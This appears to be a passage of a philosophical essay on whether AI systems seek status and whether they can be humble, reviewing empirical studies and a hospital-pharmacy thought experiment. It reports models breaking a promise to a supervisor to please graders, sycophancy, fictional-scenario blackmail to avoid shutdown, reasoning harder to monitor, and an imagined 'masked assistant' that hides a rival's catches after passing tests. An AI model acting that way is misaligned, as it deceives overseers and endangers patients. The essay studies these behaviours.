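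In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) adds that the role of assistant comes with a job but no biography or lasting memory. When asked about itself, an assistant has to put together an answer from its training and the wording of the question.

### Four things that can look like vanity

A waiter may know exactly who ranks where in the kitchen and enjoy explaining it, speak more carefully to the head chef than to the dishwasher, and try hard to please his customers. Each of these is common in waiters who have no interest in being head waiter. A waiter may also want that job so badly that he lets a colleague's orders go cold to make himself look better.

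Language models can talk about status, including their own. They can also show status sensitivity, which means responding to cues about rank, and seek approval by producing whatever a user or grader will rate highly. A status drive is a standing motive to gain or keep status, strong enough to shape choices even when this hinders other goals. Of the four, only a status drive closely resembles the concern humble people are supposed to lack.

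The word "standing" matters because models are good at playing parts. A model will write jealous lines if prompted to play a jealous rival, but a standing status drive would have to show up when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

### What models say about pride and envy

Yazan asked four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8) which of two qualities a future update should improve in them. The 32 qualities came from five questionnaires that psychologists use with people, and Yazan paired every quality with every other, in both orders. On average, the models chose honesty in 84.3 per cent of its pairings and caring about the people they work with in 80.2 per cent. They also often chose qualities to do with understanding oneself. They chose the eight self-esteem qualities in an average of only 25.5 per cent of pairings, and chose pride least often of all 32 qualities,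 at 9.7 per cent.

Yazan suggests several explanations for this other than humility. The models may have treated their self-esteem as high enough already, just as a man who spends his bonus on a new roof instead of a suit may already own plenty of suits. They may have treated self-esteem as irrelevant to an assistant's job, or training may have taught them that claiming pride is out of character.

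A change of wording gives some support to the last explanation. When Yazan asked about an update to "an AI assistant" instead of "you", pride rose from 17.7 to 37.1 per cent in Claude, and satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1 to 41.9 per cent in Gemma. A model that recommends such qualities more often for other assistants than for itself is probably following a rule about how to talk about itself.

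Pride in Yazan's list is also closer to self-satisfaction than to a wish for rank, and none of the six groups of qualities was about outranking anyone. The models also gave low marks to independence from other people's judgments, which does not suggest indifference to what people think. Some of the preferences look weak, since nearly half of the clear choices by Claude and Qwen flipped when the two options swapped places. Averaging over both orders stops this from distorting the ranking, but it doesn't make the preferences stronger.

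Models can sound very different when asked about envy. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) asked eight models how strongly they reacted to being outdone by another named model. The averages ran from 4.73 to 6.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, with GPT-5-mini near the top. Asked whether it was hard to bear GPT-5-mini being more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote: "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." In another questionnaire, most models rated themselves more favourably than an imaginary sibling.

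The questions seem more likely than the models to explain why the two studies' results differ, though the studies did use different models, and some could in principle be modest and others envious. Yazan told the models that there was no right answer and that nobody was scoring them, whereas an envy questionnaire is written as if there is some envy to rate. People's self-ratings have their own problems, but a model may also write a jealous reply simply because the question reads like the start of one. Both studies recorded what models said about status or self-worth, not what they would give up for it.

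### Giving up points to stay ahead

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also had eight models play a game in which each choice gave points to the model and to a rival. In one version, option A gave the model 5 points and the rival 7, while option B gave the model 4 and the rival 2. After the model had chosen, the researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind and let it change its choice. They then showed it a choice the rival had supposedly made and let it change again.

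Some models gave up points to hold the rival back. Llama 4 Maverick grew harsher as the game went on and accepted losses to make the rival lose more. In one exchange, a Qwen 3 model began cooperatively but gave up four points after the rival made an aggressive move. Grok-3-mini mostly tried to maximize its own score.

The intermediate cases are harder to interpret. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral Small as cooperative, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 as competitive behind their ethical explanations, yet by their account all three reliably chose option B. Mistral's explanation described the choice as fair, which is strange because B leaves the chooser one point worse off and the rival five points worse off. The summary scores don't resolve the ambiguity, because the score for putting oneself first rises when a model takes fewer points for itself.

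This game comes closer than the other experiments to showing a status drive, because accepting a loss to keep a rival down is what such a drive would look like. But the instructions presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and drew attention to the effect on the other model, and the researchers then announced who was winning. A racing cyclist who slows down to spoil a rival's sprint isn't necessarily envious, since the point of a race is to win. Llama may have hurt its rival for a similar reason. The game would be more informative if the researchers asked only for a high score and never mentioned who was ahead.

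### Senior and junior copies

In a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment with American airmen. In the original, each airman made difficult visual judgments with a partner he could not see and believed to be of a different rank. Barkett replaced the airmen with pairs of language models. Each model rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, saw its partner's rating, and could then change its own. Barkett counted any move of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating as deference.

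In the most important condition, both partners were copies of the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Barkett told one copy it was the senior expert and team leader, and told the other it was a junior trainee. The junior copy deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the senior copy in 24 per cent. The table shows all six conditions, with about 500 trials in each.

| First and second model | Their labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
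|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence of status sensitivity, since the copies differed only in their labels. But they aren't evidence of a status drive, because the junior copy had no chance to seek promotion and the senior copy gave up nothing to keep its position.

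Even the models' sensitivity to status may be mostly obedience. In a pilot study, Barkett described the partners' credentials without saying who was in charge, and the gap was only six points and not statistically significant. The large gap appeared after Barkett told the models whose judgment should take precedence. A new employee can likewise follow a rule to check with a supervisor without being in awe of the supervisor.

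Barkett also concludes that ability matters more than rank, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred about three-quarters of the time whatever its label. But the stronger model deferred just as often when the labels were equal, so it is doubtful that either had identified which was better. There may be a more mundane explanation, since two copies of one model will probably often give the same rating, and neither can defer when they already agree.

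### Shopping for a first date

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model a chance to spend money on status. The model played 50 invented residents of Los Angeles for five simulated days, and these characters bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In one condition, they also went on first dates. Each character learned one thing their date was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the couple then talked for 80 turns.

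Status goods made up about 35 per cent of purchases when the characters dated and 21 per cent when they did not. With invented brands the figures were 29 and 18 per cent, so Gemma was not just repeating associations with real brands like Chanel from its training data. When the researchers stopped prices from rising, the share among dating characters rose to 48 per cent, which suggests that the goods' appeal did not come from high prices. Dating also made characters more likely to give large public donations (35 against 26 per cent) and to repost videos of political outrage (42 against 29 per cent).

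Before each decision, the program prompted Gemma to answer what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the character was, and what such a person would do. Gemma was therefore predicting how somebody else would shop. The characters behave like people who want to impress, but Gemma could produce that behavior without wanting to impress anyone, just as a novelist can write a convincing social climber without being one. Cross and colleagues use the characters as stand-ins for people, and argue that status symbols spread because people imitate what they see others do.

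The dates also changed two things at once, giving the characters an audience and filling their memories with talk of watches and handbags. Fashion came up in 85.6 per cent of the dates. Couples who spent their 80 turns discussing camping might have bought camping gear instead. The experiment shows that Gemma can reproduce human status sensitivity in considerable detail, but it gives little evidence of what Gemma would do when it isn't playing a person.

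### Pleasing the grader and the user

The evidence for approval-seeking is much stronger. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

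A single example proves little, and telling a model what its grader likes is a poor test because the model may notice that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers' longer paper, describes one model that sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by further training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

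Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it could not finish its task without that tool. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

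This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model seek a grader's approval, though the finished o3 may behave differently after safety training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to win users' approval by telling them what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found it in five leading assistants. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which helps explain how training produces sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much.

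Developers can also choose whom a model tries to please. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please.

This has something in common with vanity, because a verdict takes the place of what it is meant to judge. The geneticist who checks who has cited him before looking at his results makes this substitution, as did the model that answered 4. But Roberts and Wood's vain person wants admiration because it seems to make her important. A grader scores an answer, and nothing in these experiments suggests that models treat a high score as raising their own worth or putting them above other models. A flatterer also praises someone else's cleverness, whereas vain people want their own praised.

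A pupil who has worked out what the examiner likes is a closer comparison. He may write things he doesn't believe and soon forget them. That is a fault, and a dangerous one in a system people rely on, but it needn't involve wanting to be admired. The pupil might also be vain, but we couldn't tell that from his exam answers.

### A social network for AI agents

A status drive should be easier to see where there is little to gain except status. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network for AI agents, which are language models set up to act on their own over long periods. They post, comment and vote, and votes add up to a public score called karma. Some of them talk about status. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the best-connected agents with their self-descriptions, which include "The King of Moltbook", though the agents' owners may have written these.

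Researchers disagree about whether votes affect how the agents behave. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. Agents with the most karma wrote about 60 per cent of their posts after their most popular one. In a group of 9,214 agents, 71 per cent wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions after their most popular post than before it.

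Both results can be explained without a status drive. Among agents with middling karma, only about 35 per cent of posts came after the agent's most popular one, which is fewer than we would expect if votes encouraged posting. Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted from their self-descriptions during their first week, so later posts would probably have been less in character anyway.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) made a better comparison in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They divided each agent's posts into blocks of, for example, ten, and checked whether the next block moved towards the posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The results were almost the same, so the agents did not seem to be learning what was popular and writing more of it.

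Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied a social site for AI agents and found that 91.4 per cent of agents who posted never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, a similar site for people, posters take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. Someone who wanted to be admired would at least look at the replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the agents mostly follow a checklist, which they fetch from the site every half hour. The site's advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step on that checklist.

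This counts against a status drive, but not decisively. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes, and agents kept no memory from one session to the next. Like Saul on his desert island, an agent might have cared about status but had little opportunity to pursue it. Human owners can also tell an agent what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) proposes using the half-hourly rhythm to detect this, since a post ordered by a human can come at any time. Without such a check, even clear attempts to gain karma might reflect the owner's aims rather than the model's.

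### How to test for a status drive

Højmark and colleagues say that researchers could use their method to study other dispositions, and it would suit concern for status well. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which other models and their developers greatly admire programs that use double quotation marks, while graders and users prefer single ones. They could train a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. Both copies would then do ordinary programming tasks that involve no rival or ranking.

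A model that only seeks approval should follow the graders or the users. A model with a status drive should sometimes give up their approval to gain admiration, across many kinds of tasks. The researchers could then add documents in which every other model receives the same admiration, to see whether the model still gives up approval for it.

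## Would an AI with no concern for status be humble?

Suppose researchers ran that test on a future assistant and found no status drive at all. The assistant might be like Inge, the mountain rescuer who never cared about credit and is humble on several of the accounts, or it might be like a stone, which has no concern for credit but isn't humble.

### Three machines in a pharmacy

A hospital pharmacy might use three machines to check children's prescriptions. The first is a calculator. A pharmacist types in a child's weight and the dose per kilogram, and the calculator multiplies them.

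The second is an assistant built on a language model. It multiplies too, but when someone enters a six-year-old's weight as 44 kilograms, it asks whether they meant pounds. A rival company's system checks the same prescriptions. When that system catches a dangerous drug interaction that the assistant missed, the assistant passes on the warning, says which system found it, and checks for that interaction from then on. The assistant cares about truth and about patients at least functionally, which means stable patterns in how it works steer what it looks for, recommends and will give up, whether or not it feels anything. None of these patterns concerns its own rank.

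The third machine is a masked assistant. Its early versions disparaged the rival system, so the developers penalised this until it no longer happened in their tests. In conversation, the assistant now credits the rival as readily as the second machine does. But it leaves the rival's best catches out of the monthly summary it writes, which the hospital uses to decide which system should get the difficult cases. The pharmacists need to know about those catches, so the omission puts patients at risk for the sake of the assistant's rank.

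The evidence on today's language models is much clearer about approval-seeking than about a status drive, so nobody knows which of the two assistants these models resemble more.

| Account | Calculator | Assistant | Masked assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Roberts and Wood's early view) | No, though it fits the bare wording | Yes, by human standards | No |
| Absence (their later view) | No, because it has no aims | Yes, if its aims are real | No |
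| Indifference (Schueler; Arpaly and Schroeder) | No for Schueler; yes on a literal reading of Arpaly and Schroeder | Yes, if it isn't after admiration | No |
| Self-forgetfulness | No, because it has no attention to direct | Yes, if it has a self to forget | Perhaps, when no rival is involved |
| Nonentitlement (Leary) | No, because it has no view of what it is owed | Yes, if it has such a view | Perhaps |
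| Will power (Statman) | No | No, because it has nothing to resist | Only if it restrains itself for a good reason |

A calculator has no concern for status, but that lack is an unusual disposition only in something that can care about status. Roberts excludes the calculator by requiring an "intelligent" lack of concern, one that belongs to a life with aims beyond the self. Schueler's and Leary's accounts also exclude it, because Schueler's modest people know that they have real accomplishments and Leary's humble people believe that their accomplishments entitle them to nothing special. Only Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, not caring how one ranks, seems to include it. It would be unfair to call this a serious mistake, because they were defining a trait of people, but their definition does assume a subject that can care about status.

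The second machine does well on every account except Statman's. On his account, it isn't humble, for the same reason that Inge isn't. But if the argument from temptation is really about credit, this means only that the machine deserves no praise for self-control.

The masked assistant clearly fails the first three accounts because it pursues rank in ways that are bad for the patients. The other verdicts are less certain. While it works on an ordinary prescription, it may process only weights and doses, much as Pavel the interpreter thinks only about the witness. It may also try to get the difficult cases while representing itself as having no right to them. On Leary's account, it would then have to be judged like the novelist who longs for the best table but doesn't think she deserves it. That seems the wrong verdict on a machine that hides a rival's successes, which is another reason to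 think nonentitlement can't be the whole of humility.

The masked assistant is closer to Benjamin Franklin, who gave up overbearing words but kept trying to get his way, than to Tomas, who deleted his angry letter because he thought better of it. So Statman's account does not favour the masked assistant just because it alone has something to master. It would be more like Tomas if, while writing the summary, it noticed a pull to leave out a catch and included it for the patients' sake.

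### Can a machine have a virtue?

Some philosophers would reject every "yes" in the table. Tabaczek (2024) reports in *Virtuous AI?* that Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued in 2022 that AI systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous. They rely on Aristotle's view that an action shows virtue only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the action for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* restates the main objection, which is that virtuous people have made good reasons part of how they experience a situation, whereas an artificial agent only infers patterns of behaviour. An artificial agent can therefore do the same thing as a virtuous person without doing it for the right reasons.

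The two assistants illustrate the point, since they thank the rival in the same words. But what guides their behavior differs, and that matters to patients even if neither machine experiences anything. So the objection is very strong against inferring humility from polite conversation, but weaker against inferring it from evidence of what the assistant will give up and for what.

It is also unclear how much feeling humility needs. Compassion without any feeling for the person who suffers hardly seems like compassion. But humility, on Roberts and Wood's view, can consist in not feeling something, as when the surgeon hears about her friend's promotion and feels no envy. A machine that feels nothing would easily meet that condition, but its lack of envy might then be no more remarkable than its lack of pain. The best answer is that there is a functional kind of envy. The masked assistant has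 it when it hides the rival's catches, and the second assistant lacks it, although it is a similar machine.

Tabaczek approaches the question through Thomas Aquinas. On a minimal definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition that improves how an agent uses one of its powers. A text-editing program might qualify if it learned from its users to correct words missing from its dictionary, even though an engineer had set its goal. But Aquinas thought that moral virtues involve emotions, and that human virtues help people towards an ultimate end, the contemplation of God, which they can discover and freely choose. Tabaczek therefore considers properly human virtues impossible for a machine.

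Tabaczek suggests speaking of "artificial" or "machine-based" virtues instead, and lists humility among them, under temperance. He works out only one example in detail, a medical system with machine-based prudence. Humility would be harder to work out, because temperance moderates desires and the second assistant doesn't desire rank. A Thomist could define machine humility as a stable disposition to keep one's own rank from interfering with the task, which the second assistant would have and the masked assistant wouldn't. Tabaczek admits that traditional thinkers may dislike these terms because they blur the line between people and machines, and says that new words might serve better.

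DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes a more modest view, treating machine virtues as "functional dispositions in output" with no psychology behind them. A humble model in this sense expresses as much doubt as its confidence warrants, cites sources where a claim depends on them, and doesn't assert what it can't justify. DeVilling distinguishes this from calibration, which is a match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as a certainty, it misleads its users and is not humble.

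An advantage of this view is that anyone can test it. But DeVilling describes how a model handles its limits, which is closer to Whitcomb and colleagues' account of humility than to a low-concern one. The masked assistant could express exactly the right amount of doubt about every dose. DeVilling might rightly reply that the monthly summary is also output, and that it is unfair. But nobody would think to compare the summary with the rival's record without first suspecting that the machine wanted something.

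Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, offers a way to keep several of these views. Some theories define a virtue by its reliable results, others by the good motives behind it. A knife has a virtue of the first kind if it cuts well. Ohlhorst thinks many existing AI systems lack what virtues of the second kind require, though he allows that agency may come in degrees and that some systems can weigh reasons in a rudimentary way. Others are more optimistic, including Okamoto (2023), whose *Clockwork Courage* defends virtuous robots.

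On Ohlhorst's scheme, a machine could have results-based humility if concern for rank reliably didn't affect its work. The masked assistant fails even this test, because it is reliable only in the situations its developers checked. Whether the second assistant also has motive-based humility depends on whether its functional care for patients counts as a motive. Someone who thinks motives require consciousness will say it doesn't, or that we can't tell.

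### A self to forget and something to care about

A machine needs some representation of itself before it can be self-forgetful. Language models have at least a limited one, since they can describe their abilities and name the company that made them.

It is unclear whether "itself" would refer to a single conversation, the character that appears in all of them, or the product the hospital bought. A single conversation gains nothing from a better ranking next month, because it will be over by then. The masked assistant's omissions benefit the product. A system could seek status for a product without anything like a person's sense of self, since it would only need to keep track of one thing as its own and try to place it above others.

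That suggests that a machine is a candidate for humility if it has no status drive but is complex enough that it could have had one. A calculator is too simple, but the second assistant qualifies because the masked assistant is the same sort of machine and does have a status drive.

To be humble, the assistant also needs aims beyond itself, though Roberts doesn't require them to be good. By that standard, an assistant that worked selflessly to sell as many of one company's pills as possible could be humble, as could the white supremacist who wants no credit.

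The more likely problem is that the assistant may only appear to care about patients. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a grader's approval. Suppose the assistant questions odd weights only because graders reward such questions. It might still have no interest in rank, but it would stop looking out for patients as soon as graders rewarded something else, and its indifference to rank would only serve its pursuit of approval. Researchers would therefore have to know what an assistant cares about, as well as whether it cares about status, before calling it humble.

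### Traits that designers choose

One reader commenting on *Listing the virtues from Claude’s “Constitution”*, an essay about the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models, objects that developers train for virtue by giving the model a list of good traits and rewarding it for complying, whereas real virtues grow out of practice. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* also emphasises development. Virtue theorists describe people as becoming, in stages, more sensitive to what matters and better able to control their responses. On this view, we have to judge a disposition by its place in the agent's whole life as well as by single actions.

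But Inge did not choose her temperament either. If her indifference to credit can be part of a humble character, it seems arbitrary to say that an assistant's can't be just because an engineer intended it. A designer does control far more than a parent, whose child already wants things, so the designer deserves more of the credit or blame for how the trait turns out.

Designers may also have selfish reasons for wanting humble machines. A company benefits from an assistant that never asks for anything, and slaveholders praised humility in people they wanted to control. The assistant's humility could still be genuine, but these motives mean we shouldn't take the company's word for how much humility is good for the assistant, particularly if such systems might one day have interests of their own.

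Origins matter more as evidence of an assistant's motives. Another reader of the same essay imagines a model being trained on a conversation with a simulated suicidal user. The model recognises what the trainers probably want and recommends a crisis line, but it reasons privately that the company wants to avoid liability and that it would rather help the person more deeply. Rewarding the answer may also strengthen that reasoning. Similarly, two assistants could thank a rival for catching a mistake during training, one because the correction protected a child and the other because graders like modest machines. If the grader sees only the thanks, it gives both the same reward. The reader is speculating, but this is a plausible way for a developer who wanted an assistant that cares about the child to end up with one that wants to please graders.

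### Whose temptations set the standard?

When Roberts and Wood call the surgeon humble for feeling no envy, they are comparing her with typical human beings. By that standard, the second assistant is extraordinary, since almost no human pharmacist could watch a rival get the credit every day for years without ever feeling envious.

Comparing the AI with other machines gives a different answer. If no other assistant had a status drive, the AI would be ordinary, and if a competitor then released a vain one, the AI would become humbler without changing at all. The same problem arose with the vain person in an even vainer profession, and Roberts and Wood's absolute ideal solves it here too. The comparison with humans explains why we notice the surgeon's humility, but it need not be part of what humility is.

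A comparison can still help us decide which virtues to train for. Some theories that Ohlhorst describes treat virtues as the excellent functioning of whatever capacities an agent has, so nobody expects a colour-blind person to be good at matching colours. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* goes further, arguing that the virtues of a truly humanlike AI would be very strange to us because its needs, body and experience of time would differ so much from ours.

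Foot thought of virtues as corrections to common human faults. A similar list for language models would differ from hers and would probably begin with candour. DeVilling describes a commercial model that, in October 2024, told a user it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. In a person, such unfounded confidence would look like arrogance. DeVilling attributes it to human raters' preference for confident, complete answers, which could produce this behaviour in a model with no wish to seem important. Training such a model to care less about status would probably not have fixed the problem.

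Human temptations are relevant to language models, but not to calculators, because language models learn from human writing. Finding no status drive in a language model would therefore be more surprising than finding none in a machine that had never processed human writing, and we would learn more from it about the model's later training.

### Secure self-worth in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has had to make some of these choices for a real system. In January 2026, it published a constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should act and why. The essay on the constitution's virtues lists those it encourages, including humility, equanimity, graciousness about one's own errors, and psychological security, which the constitution describes as "a settled, secure sense of its own identity". The essay found little sign in it of modesty, pride, ambition or selflessness.

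The humility recommended in the constitution is mainly about the limits of what Claude can see. It says that the world is large and complicated and that Claude will often fail to understand it, so Claude should be careful about overriding things it cannot replace. This is close to Whitcomb and colleagues' idea of owning one's limitations. An assistant could follow this advice perfectly and still want to be admired more than any other assistant.

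The passages on security bear more directly on low concern for status. Anthropic wants Claude to have a settled sense of dignity and self-worth, and to help people out of something like generosity, not servility. It doesn't want Claude's security to depend on approval, performing well or never making mistakes. An assistant like that would have little reason to chase admiration, so it might well meet Schueler's definition. But its low concern for status would come from self-worth. In Roberts and Wood's terms, the constitution gives Claude something like importance as a person, in the hope that Claude won't need other people's praise.

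Roberts and Keller would both recognise the strategy, but Dunnington would object that a humble person shouldn't rely on a sense of worth at all. The constitution's approach has an advantage over Dunnington's for an assistant that answers to millions of people, because an assistant with no regard for itself might give way to a doctor who shouted at it and let a wrong dose through.

But someone can be secure without being humble, as Aristotle's great-souled man is. A very secure assistant might be calmly indifferent when the rival catches its mistake, and go on making it. To guard against this, the constitution also asks Claude to acknowledge its errors and directs its concern towards the people it helps. Nobody has tested whether security and humility support each other in a language model, as Roberts thinks they do in people.

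It is also uncertain whether Claude has moral standing. If it has none, talk of its dignity and self-worth is a way of shaping its behaviour, and we should judge that talk by the behaviour it produces. If Claude does have some standing, training it to regard itself as worthless would come close to training it to be servile, in Hill's sense of giving up a moral status one really has. Anthropic's choice is the safer one while we don't know which is true.

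### Does the trait hold up under competition?

A constitution describes what its writers hope for. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a study of 300,000 conversations, notes that the document outlines Claude's values only broadly and that each Claude model was given slightly different character training. Lindsey gives a more serious reason for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

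OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar problem with training a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the kind of document the model had seen made little difference. These are early results, and other versions of the method may do better.

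Training a model directly on the situations in a test can make the test uninformative without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that models from several companies had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar scenarios stopped the blackmail in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The masked assistant has the same history. The digest adds that teaching models why a kind of behaviour is good seems to carry over better than teaching them what to do.

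These findings matter for the philosophical question because a virtue has to be fairly stable. If an assistant is gracious in conversation but hides a rival's successes when it writes reports, its graciousness is only a habit of conversation. Humans are inconsistent too, and Roberts accepts that someone can be free of envy and still be vain, but that person is free of envy at work, at home and on holiday. A trait that disappears when the task changes is much less like a virtue, even a partial one.

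The hospital could test the second assistant by putting it in situations where an assistant that cared about status would have something to gain. It could tell the assistant that the rival will replace it at the end of the month unless it writes the more impressive summary, or have a doctor call it stupid just before the rival is proved right. The hospital could also give it several weeks of work with no sign that anyone is checking. If the assistant still reported the rival's catches fairly, that would be good evidence that its indifference to rank was stable.

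The results would need careful reading. An assistant might argue against being replaced because the rival misses overdoses in newborns, which would be no more self-important than Lincoln dismissing McClellan. It might also try hard to beat the rival because the hospital asked for a contest. Cases in which getting ahead conflicts with protecting the patients would be more informative.

Even then, an assistant might leave out a catch by mistake. Reading its written reasoning would help, but perhaps less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If one internal pattern appeared whenever the assistant shortened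 the list of a rival's successes, and suppressing that pattern restored the full list, the hospital would have good reason to think it had bought the masked assistant.
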